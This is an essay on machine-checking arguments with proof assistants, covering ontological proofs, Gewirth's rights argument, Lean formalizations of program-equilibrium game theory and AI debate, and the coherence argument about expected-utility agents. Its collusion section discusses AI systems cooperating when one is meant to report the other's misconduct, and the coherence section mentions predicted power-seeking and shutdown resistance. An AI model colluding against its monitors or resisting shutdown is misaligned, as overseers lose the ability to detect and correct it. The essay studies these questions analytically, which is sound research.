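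This leads to a paradox if every formula defines a property. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let k be the abstract object that encodes only K. If k exemplifies K, then k encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so k does not exemplify K. If k does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K. Zalta therefore did not allow formulas about encoding to define properties.

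The restriction had a loophole, which came to light when Kirchner embedded the theory in Isabelle (*Representation and Partial Automation of the Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Isabelle/HOL*, 2023 version). It did not apply to encoding inside a description of the form "the thing that ...". An example is the sentence "the thing that is x and encodes a property it does not exemplify is an object". If x encodes such a property, the sentence is true. Otherwise, the description refers to nothing and the sentence is false. The sentence therefore defines a property that belongs to exactly the same things as K, which brings back the paradox.

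Kirchner says the embedding played a vital part in discovering the inconsistency in the theory, and he could immediately offer several ways to fix it. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2019) describes how work with the embedding led to changes in the theory. It also describes earlier discoveries made with simpler provers. One was an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a paper had left as an exercise. Another was that a reconstruction of Anselm's medieval argument for God needed only one premise instead of three.

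An embedding can also allow proofs of statements that do not follow from the original theory's axioms. Kirchner represented Zalta's theory by a particular mathematical model, and such statements may be true in that model. Kirchner therefore added a layer in which proofs can use only the theory's own axioms and rules. This precaution was unnecessary for Gödel's argument, because in the logic it uses, everything true in all the models is also provable.

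### From agency to rights

Alan Gewirth's argument, published in 1978, is closer to the arguments people make about AI agents. It starts from the claim that someone acts for a purpose and concludes that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The computer scientist András Kornai has suggested using it to constrain advanced AI, since an AI agent that reasoned correctly would have to respect these rights. In outline, the argument is:

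1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as good too.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. I claim this right because I am an agent, so I must accept that every other agent has it.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalized the argument in Isabelle in 2018, using an embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic. They defined having a right to something as its being obligatory that nobody interferes with it. The outline does not get from "good" to "obligatory", so they had to supply premises such as these:

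- Whatever is an agent is essentially an agent.
- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.

They presented the last premise as implicit, a variation on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", and cited a passage where Gewirth says something close to it. With these premises the argument is valid. Freedom and well-being are good for every agent, and necessarily so because agents are essentially agents. Every agent therefore ought to have them, so having them ought to be possible. If interference would make that impossible, it follows that nobody ought to interfere.

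The weak point is the premise that connects "good" with "ought". In the formal version, goodness is always goodness for a particular agent, but obligation is not relative to anyone. An AI agent that cares only about its own purposes could agree that its freedom is good for it and deny that this puts anyone, itself included, under an obligation. Alasdair MacIntyre made much the same objection in 1981, before the argument was formalized, when he argued that needing something is quite different from having a right to it. Formalizing the argument turned the disputed step into a premise that a critic can reject without disputing the rest of the proof.

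### Did the results change anyone's mind?

Two of these three cases were already close to formal. Gödel wrote mostly in symbols, and Zalta's theory is an axiomatic system. They show that a contradiction can go unnoticed for four decades even in a short, well-known formal text, but they provide little evidence of how well the method works on prose. Gewirth's argument is better evidence, but the formalizers had to choose many of the premises themselves. Another team might have chosen different ones, so the result shows that one reconstruction is valid but doesn't settle whether the argument is valid as Gewirth wrote it.

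It is also hard to find anyone who has changed their mind about God or human rights because of a formal proof. The mathematician Timothy Chow dismissed the contradiction in Gödel's premises as a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller replied in the thread *Odifreddi* (2022) that, as far as he knew, nobody had reported it before. Both points are fair, since adding one clause fixes the problem, but the original argument is worthless without it. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves further investigation of the computational results to theologians and philosophers.

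On narrower questions, the provers did expose experts' mistakes. Hájek had claimed that two axioms in Anderson's version, the counterparts of axioms 4 and 5 above, already followed from the others. Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that this was true only if the same individuals exist in every world, which Anderson had not intended. Hájek apparently accepted the reply and included both axioms in a new version of the argument. Benzmüller and colleagues found that Hájek's original claim holds whether or not the same individuals exist in every world. The conclusion of Hájek's new version also follows without the two axioms.

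Anderson had also mentioned a mixed reading, in which only some uses of "there is" and "every" are restricted to what exists in a given world. On that reading, the counterpart of axiom 5 does not follow from the other axioms, which is what Anderson would have wanted. But Nitpick found a countermodel to the conclusion, so on that reading the argument does not prove that God exists.

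## Which results about AI agents and alignment have been machine-checked?

Researchers have also used proof assistants to check a few results from AI safety. The main ones concern programs that can read each other's source code, debates between two AI systems in front of a human judge, and the boundary between an agent and its environment. All three were already mathematical before anyone formalized them in a proof assistant, which makes them more like Arrow's theorem than Gewirth's argument.

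### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

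In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before acting. One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two identical copies cooperate, but adding a single space to one makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano et al., 2014) studies a less fragile program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

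FairBot can search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore analysed a version with a limit on proof length, DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all possible proofs of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC cooperates only when the opponent does too, so no opponent can exploit it.

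Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, about 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

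### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. The system can prove from the programs' code that if P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

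The steps are short, though they seem to produce a proof from nothing. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then both copies cooperate".

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combined with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of P.
2. If P has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true.
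3. By steps 1 and 2, if Ψ is provable, then P is true. That is just what Ψ says, so these steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ is therefore provable, and by step 3, P is true. The whole argument is a proof of P, and the programs can find it.

For DUPOC, the proof must also fit in k characters. The proof contains k only as a number written in binary. Doubling k doubles the available space but adds only one digit to that number, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

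The same reasoning also shows that two copies of CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other for large k. CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC because it cooperates by default, but when it plays a copy of itself, the self-fulfilling statement is that both defect.

### The Lean versions

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, presented the first Lean formalization of this kind of game theory. It covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program against itself. The researchers proved the outcome for every pair by hand and had Lean check the proofs. They then built an AI pipeline that turns a strategy described in ordinary language into a Lean-checked theorem about what the strategy does. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again on its own.

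Duclaux and colleagues expanded the collection to twelve programs and 78 pairs. Some programs always make the same choice, some simulate their opponent, and others search for proofs. Lean checked the outcomes of 69 pairs. For the other nine, it checked that the outcome depends on an open question about the length of proofs. To confirm that the theorems mean what they should, a reader has to inspect ten definitions, including those of a proof's length and of what a program plays against a given opponent. The reader also has to trust Foundation, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic, which supplies the definition of a proof.

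The formal theorems have to specify k, the maximum length in characters of the proofs the programs search for. CUPOD(10) cooperates with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about it, whereas CUPOD with a limit of a billion characters defects. Each outcome theorem in Lean therefore covers either every k or every sufficiently large k. For two copies of DUPOC, the proof shows that some threshold exists but does not compute it, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a limit of a billion characters is enough.

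Failed searches cause a deeper problem, because proving that a search failed can take more characters than the search allowed. For example, a program might search for a proof, of up to k characters, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. So the search fails and the program defects, but proving this takes more than k characters.

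This matters when one program has to predict what another will do after a failed search. One of the twelve programs, CupodTrollBot, searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates unless it finds one. Against DUPOC it finds none and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would need a proof, within k characters, that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, the proof system can also prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of up to about n symbols. Whether it can do this is an open question in logic.

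PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited proof search exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, but whether two copies of it cooperate depends on the open question above.

### The shared proof system

Critch and colleagues listed some properties that the proof system should have, mostly concerning efficiency, but did not choose a particular one. They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They also gave an argument for this that they said is not quite valid. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, which suggests that they do opposite things, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC would be the one to defect. However, the exchange does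 not extend to the proof checker that both programs use, so a proof about cooperation might become invalid, or longer, when the two actions are exchanged.

A formalization needs a definite proof system. Duclaux and colleagues chose Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and added a symbol for each action. An extra axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof then always gives another valid proof of the same length, which makes the symmetry argument work:

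- DUPOC's search for a proof that CUPOD cooperates succeeds exactly when CUPOD's search for a proof that DUPOC defects succeeds.
- If both searches succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had found a proof that it cooperates. This is impossible in a system that proves only true statements.
- So both searches fail, and each program falls back on its default. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k.

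The tempting argument assumes that the proof system is symmetric without stating it, so this is a hidden assumption in the strict sense. Critch and colleagues found it without a proof assistant. The Lean work made the assumption precise and showed that it is sufficient, but the result is proved only for this system. The argument would not apply to a system in which proofs about defection are slightly longer than proofs about cooperation. The two programs must also search for proofs in the same system up to the same length, whereas Bárász and colleagues' unlimited FairBots can cooperate even if they use different systems.

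The formalization also showed that one of the listed properties was stronger than necessary. Step 1 of the Löb argument requires the system to check its own proofs, and Critch and colleagues assumed that this takes a proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the original's. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough. This took 96,000 of their 159,000 lines of Lean. Critch's 2019 article on the bounded theorem had already allowed for other rates of growth.

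### An error in a worked example

Critch and colleagues also described DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. As an easy exercise, they asked what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong, because DIMCID defects against every program if k is large enough. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended into a proof of the statement DIMCID searches for, which makes it defect. It follows by Löb's theorem that DIMCID provably defects, whatever the opponent does.

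Their printed proof does not account for the few characters that extending a proof adds, which could push that proof over the limit of k. Critch and colleagues allow for this in a similar proof by requiring the original proof to fit within half the limit.

Of the six defects, the error in the exercise comes closest to being an ambiguity in a word. In everyday English, "my cooperation implies your defection" suggests that cooperating would lead the other player to defect, which is false of a program that always cooperates. The code uses the logical "if", which does not mean that one thing leads to another. Duclaux and colleagues present the correction as a consequence of Löb's theorem and do not credit Lean with finding the mistake.

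### From outcomes to collusion

Duclaux and colleagues used the proved outcomes for eight of the programs to calculate the equilibria of the game in which each player chooses a program. They did this calculation outside Lean. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but in others both players always cooperate. In all of these, each player chooses DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9.

They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. The outcomes for two pairs of programs depend on the open question about failed searches. When the researchers assumed that the short proofs don't exist, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, 959 did.

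Cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. If developers use one system to report another's misconduct, for example, cooperation between the two is collusion. Such systems rarely have complete access to each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only the probability of facing each opponent. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program its opponent is.

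In one set of experiments, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. DUPOC is no longer protected against exploitation when it may be mistaken about its opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved a general result about games in which each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. If players don't randomize, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. How far this applies to two language models is an empirical question that depends on what they can learn about each other.

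Other work in Lean deals with agents that can't read each other's code. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras routes agents through a wrapper that binds them to what they declare. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* analyses such a wrapper for games in which cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, but risky otherwise. With the wrapper, declaring "cooperate" is never worse than the alternative.

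The theorem assumes that a declaration truthfully reflects what the agent intends. The Lean code includes one example that satisfies this assumption and one that violates it, so the assumption can be met but is not automatically true. The violating example is a useful safeguard. No such example exists for the safety condition in Li's definition of an aligned AI, because every AI satisfies it.

### Debate in front of a human judge

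In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides who wins. They hoped that a human could judge a debate about a problem too complex for the human to solve unaided. They analysed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

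They model the problem as a long computation that repeatedly asks for human judgements. Each judgement is "yes" with some probability, since people don't always agree. Irving then formalized the main theorem about such judgements in Lean. The code in Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, shows how the debate works. The debaters are Alice and Bob, and the judge is Vera:

- At each step of the computation, Alice states the probability that the next result is 1.
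- If Bob accepts this probability, the protocol draws 0 or 1 accordingly, and the debate moves on.
- If Bob rejects it, Vera checks that one probability, and the verdict ends the debate.
- If Bob never objects, the final result is the answer.

The judge therefore checks at most one step, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation. The theorem is that the honest side's chance of winning exceeds one half by a fixed margin, whatever the other side does. This holds for Alice when the right answer is "yes" and for Bob when it is "no".

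A dishonest Alice could still shift every probability by an amount too small for Vera to detect, with the same result as if the human judges had slightly different opinions. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing the probabilities of the human judgements by some amount changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K times that amount. The larger K is, the more precisely the debaters and the judge have to estimate probabilities.

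The notes in Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* list three differences between the Lean theorem and the published one:

- The Lean version concentrates on correctness and does not cover how much memory the computation needs.
- In measuring time, it counts only requests for human judgements. Any other computation is free.
- It defines the Lipschitz condition differently. The paper compares every possible pattern of human judgement with every other, whereas the Lean version compares only the actual pattern with the alternatives.

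The last change slightly strengthens the theorem because it requires less of the computation. Suppose a computation asks the same question 10,001 times and returns the majority answer. If judges are evenly split, raising the probability of "yes" from 50% to 51% raises the chance of a "yes" majority from 50% to about 98%. Under the paper's definition, K must therefore be at least 47, even if real judges are far from evenly split. If they say "yes" 90% of the time, a K of 2.5 is enough under the Lean definition, because the majority answer will almost certainly remain "yes" until that probability falls to about 50%.

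As far as the notes show, the formalization found no error in the paper, but the new Lipschitz condition shows that part of a premise was unnecessary. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step", so these results are weak evidence about what formalization would find in a more complicated protocol.

The paper's main advance was efficiency, and the Lean theorem covers only part of it. Under the theorem, a debater who needed an enormous amount of computation between requests for human judgement would still count as efficient. Lean also cannot test whether debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that humans could have judged through careful analysis, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as a key limitation. The same researchers have since designed another protocol, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen,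 Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents.

### Agents, environments and learning

Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, describe how a world divides into an agent and its environment. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a table that gives the resulting world for each combination. For example, if the options are to take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the environments are rain and sun, the table contains four worlds.

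An agent controls an event if one of its options guarantees that the event happens and another guarantees that it doesn't. In the example, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains. An agent observes an event if it can make its choice depend on whether the event happens. This means that for any two options, the agent must also have an option that matches the first when the event happens and the second when it doesn't. If the agent can only take the umbrella or leave it, it does not observe rain. It does if we add the options "take the umbrella only if it rains" and "take it only if it is sunny".

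It follows that if there is at least one environment, an agent cannot both control and observe the same event. An agent that could do both would have an option that prevents the event whenever it happens and brings it about whenever it doesn't, which is a contradiction in any environment. The theory also allows frames with no environments, where no contradiction arises, so the theorem needs the premise that there is at least one, much as the best-option argument needed at least one option.

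Ramana Kumar formalized Cartesian frames in HOL4, a proof assistant related to Isabelle. A formal proof that control and observation exclude each other could not be completed without the premise about environments. But the exception that this premise rules out is easy to see from the definitions, so it is not evidence that the HOL4 work uncovered a mistake.

Proof assistants have also checked some of the background theory. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein proved several versions of Löb's theorem in the proof assistant Agda. Work in Isabelle covers Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. It also covers Q-learning, a method for estimating each action's long-run reward from experience.

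The premises of such theorems matter when people apply them to AI systems. The usual proof that an agent acting forever has a best policy assumes that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 both have infinite total reward, so we can't rank them by their totals. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

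## What would a proof assistant find in the argument that advanced agents maximize expected utility?

Since about 2007, AI safety researchers have argued that an agent wastes things it values unless it maximizes expected utility. They have used this idea, known as the coherence argument, to predict that advanced AI agents will gather resources and resist shutdown. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

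1. If an agent is not representable as an expected-utility maximizer, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI agents are representable as expected-utility maximizers.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Steve Omohundro, who published an early version of the argument, gave the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. As Arbital's *Coherence theorems* retells it, this person will waste a lot of money on taxi rides. "Money pump" is philosophers' term for a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.

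### Which theorem proves the first premise?

Authors often present the first premise as a mathematical result. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), looked up the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves it:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem give conditions under which preferences follow expected utility. None of them mentions dominated strategies.
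- Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief. Neither restricts the agent's preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It implies that an undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

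Thornley needed only the statements of the theorems to see this. Someone trying to prove the first premise in Lean would run into the same problem almost immediately. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent that is not representable violates completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity. That leaves four open goals, because they must prove for each axiom that violating it leads to dominated strategies, and the theorem doesn't help with any of these proofs.

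Money pumps are the obvious way to fill these gaps, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses one to defend each axiom. However, Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. Moreover, Bales (2023) explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the pump for continuity involves no guaranteed loss. It shows only that some agents who violate continuity will pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk.

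The agent from the discussion of continuity, which puts avoiding death before money, is a countermodel to the first premise. It will give up a penny to avoid any chance of death, however small, and each time it gets something it values in return. It can compare whole plans, first by the chance of death and then by expected money, and follow the best one, so it never needs to pursue a dominated strategy. Yet no utility function represents its preferences, even though they are complete.

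In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that the usual money pump for transitivity applies only to cycles, such as the one between the three cities. Preferences can fail to be transitive without forming a cycle. For example, an agent might prefer x to y and y to z but have no preference between x and z. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and therefore mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity. A proof assistant would expose this mistake because the two conditions are different formulas, and Nitpick needs only three options to find preferences that are acyclic but not transitive.

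### An agent that cannot compare its options

The dispute centres on completeness. In an example adapted from Thornley, an agent can choose among a Fabergé egg (A), the same egg plus a dollar (A+), and the agent's long-lost wedding album (B). The agent prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either.

The agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the egg and the album. If it were indifferent instead, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, but here the extra dollar doesn't.

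An agent with a gap in its preferences can still choose between the two options it hasn't ranked, for instance by tossing a coin, and its choice then doesn't show that it regards them as equally good. The fact that an agent has to choose something therefore doesn't establish completeness, although *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people have often defended completeness this way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise treats completeness as necessary for an agent to be capable of choosing actions. *Constructive Decision Theory* also reports that Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, already saw difficulties in telling indifference from incompleteness.

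The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents. In terms of the egg and the album, it works like this:

- The agent has A+ and can trade it for B. It doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept.
- It can then trade B for A. It doesn't prefer B to A, so it may accept again.
- It now has A, although it could have kept A+. It has lost a dollar for nothing, even if it knew about both offers in advance.

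Thornley's answer is that the agent should never take an option worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A+, the agent refuses A and keeps B, the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A to B.

No utility function matches these preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, show with an example about pizza toppings. Their proof takes three lines:

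1. The agent prefers neither A+ nor B to the other, so both must have the same utility.
2. It prefers neither B nor A to the other, so they must have the same utility too.
3. A+ and A therefore have the same utility. But the agent prefers A+ to A, so A+ must have a higher one, which is a contradiction.

Even this small proof depends on how it defines a utility function. Its definition requires the function to match only the agent's strict preferences, so two options with equal utility may be either tied or unranked. An agent whose only options are A and B, which it does not rank, can therefore be represented by a function that gives both the same number. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, equal utility means indifference, so an agent with any unranked pair of options has no utility function. A formalizer would have to choose between these definitions, and the claim that incomplete preferences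 are never representable is true only under the second.

### Does the blocking rule always work?

Thornley claims that the rule makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The proof of the second claim assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences if it excluded Y, for being worse than X, and left only Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would have taken X.

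Thornley adds that the proof is easy to generalize to more options. This is true for finitely many options, but for infinitely many, a proof assistant would reject the proof without a further premise that rules out an endless chain of better and better options, as it did in the argument that an agent has a best option.

A commenter found a more serious gap without using a proof assistant. Suppose an agent turns down a certain $40 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, and gets nothing. Someone then offers it $39. The rule forbids accepting, because $39 is worse than the $40 it turned down, but the agent prefers $39 to nothing. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. The original proof had assumed this without stating it. Formalizing the proof in a way that allowed for chance events would have exposed the same gap.

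The claim about immunity also has a gap, which appears if we reverse the order of the trades. Suppose the agent starts with A and can trade A for B, and then B for A+. If it keeps A, it has not turned anything down earlier, so the rule, taken literally, allows this. But keeping A is a dominated strategy, because two trades would have given the agent A+. Thornley uses this case against a different rule of Wentworth's, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. A search over three options and two choices would show that Thornley's own rule, as worded, has the same problem.

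The choice rule in Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) covers both cases because it compares whole plans. In the reversed case, the three plans end with A, B and A+. The agent discards the plan that ends with A because A+ is better, and may follow either of the others. Petersen proves by hand that agents who follow this rule never choose a plan that is strictly worse than another available one, and extends the result to uncertain outcomes. The preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. Petersen's definitions of decision trees, plans and choice rules are precise enough to be a natural starting point for a formalization.

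Gustafsson gives a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences are supposed to compel it to take the losing steps. As Thornley explains, it relies on the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach. The blocking rule violates this principle because it also depends on options the agent has already turned down.

A formalizer could build this principle into a definition without noticing. Suppose a Lean file defines a policy as a function from the remaining options to a choice, or to a probability for each choice. The blocking rule doesn't fit this definition because it depends on the past. An agent that sometimes takes A when its options are A and B must then be equally willing to do so after giving up A+. If a policy takes the agent's whole history as input, the agent can follow the blocking rule and avoid the loss. Under the first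 definition, the disputed assumption would be in the type of a function, not in the theorem's list of premises.

### Two readings of "representable"

The example with the egg and the album seems to refute the first premise, but this depends on what "representable" means. A formalizer could write it in two ways:

- Preferences: there is a utility function such that the agent finds x at least as good as y exactly when x has at least as high an expected utility as y.
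- Behaviour: there is a utility function such that whatever the agent does has at least as high an expected utility as anything else it could have done.

On the first reading, an agent with a preferential gap can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it avoids dominated strategies if it follows a rule like Petersen's. An agent that follows such a rule is therefore a countermodel to the first premise.

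On the second reading, every agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Bales shows this by assigning positive utility to each thing the agent does and zero to everything else. Even an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back counts as maximizing utility, because it may value a banana most at the first step, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. A function that gives everything the same utility also works. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of actions.

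The first premise is then vacuous, because it is about agents that are not representable and there are none. The conclusion is also true, but it applies equally to an agent that does nothing and to one that shuts down on request, so it gives no reason to expect advanced agents to seek power. A proof assistant would accept both results, but the proof of the conclusion would never use the second premise, which is a warning sign.

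Some of Thornley's critics replied that decision theory is only about external behaviour, so an agent that remembers what it turned down has complete but complicated preferences. Bales also treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour. Thornley answers that behaviour alone doesn't show whether a strategy is dominated. For example, an agent might pay to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but it may have got what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of trades.

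This point would come up early in a formalization, because a definition of "dominated" needs a preference relation over something definite, such as flavours or histories. If that relation ranks flavours while the utility function in "representable" can depend on the whole history, the two halves of the first premise are about different things.

A third reading avoids the triviality by limiting what utility can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) assumes a deterministic setting in which only the state at a final time has value. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* also finds that coherence is nontrivial when only long-term outcomes matter.

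The countermodel then returns, however. Suppose utility depends only on what the agent ends up with, and more money is always better. Consider three possible choices, of which the agent will face only one:

- Offered A for free or A+ for a cent, it pays the cent.
- Offered A or B, it takes A.
- Offered A+ or B, it takes B.

A utility function would have to rate A+ minus a cent at least as high as A, A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A+. So losing a cent would make A+ no worse, which contradicts the assumption about money. Yet none of the three choices is dominated.

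The verdict would change if the agent faced all three choices in turn and kept everything. It would end up with one of each item but a cent poorer than necessary, because it could have taken A, then B, then A+ without paying. A formal version would have to specify whether an outcome is the result of one choice or the whole series.

In a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader complains that people switch between the harmless claim that an agent can be represented as a utility maximizer and the alarming claim that it resembles one internally. If the coherence argument uses "utility maximizer" in the first sense to establish its conclusion and then in a narrower sense to predict danger, it is invalid. A proof assistant would block the switch, because one symbol cannot have both definitions. The formalizer would still have to work out which definition a particular author meant.

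### What does "liable" mean?

The step from the two premises to the conclusion depends on the word "liable". In Chang's money pump, the agent's preferences allow it to make both trades but also to refuse. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out more generally that agents who violate completeness may pursue dominated strategies, but nobody has shown that they must. The second premise is about what advanced agents will do. An agent whose preferences permit a dominated strategy might never choose one, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

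A second mismatch is between possible and actual situations. A money pump shows that an agent would lose if someone made it a certain series of offers. The second premise may mean only that advanced agents avoid dominated strategies in the situations they meet. An agent could then satisfy it and still have preferences that someone could exploit in a situation that never arises. In Lean, the user would get a possible situation from the first premise and would still have to prove that the agent faces it.

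We could make the argument valid by strengthening the second premise to the claim that an advanced agent's preferences do not permit a dominated strategy in any possible situation. Bales gives several reasons to doubt this. An agent gains nothing from being immune to offers that nobody will make. Avoiding every possible money pump takes computation, and developers could use the same effort to make the agent better at something else. Adversaries can also exploit the agent by lying or using force, which consistent preferences do not prevent.

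Bales also points to company boards. Many decide by majority vote, so their preferences can form a cycle, yet companies survive in a ruthlessly competitive market. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may push advanced agents closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they are likely to meet, without making them maximizers in every possible case. A proof assistant can't determine how strong this pressure is, because that depends on how people build and use AI systems.

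### Do the theorems still count for something?

Much of the discussion under Thornley's post was about its title. Several commenters said that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly a coherence theorem, since it derives a property of agents from principles that seem reasonable. One argued that rejecting an axiom doesn't make a theorem disappear, and compared the title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because Arrow's conditions don't always hold.

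That is correct, and a proof assistant makes it especially clear. Someone who rejects completeness can still import the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from Isabelle's archive, and it remains a true statement about agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms. But the first premise of the coherence argument is about all agents. Thornley was willing to let others use the term "coherence theorem" more broadly, and insisted only that no such theorem proves the premise. Wiedijk made a similar mistake when he remarked that Arrow's theorem holds for infinitely many voters. In both cases the theorem is correct, but a prose summary omits one of its conditions.

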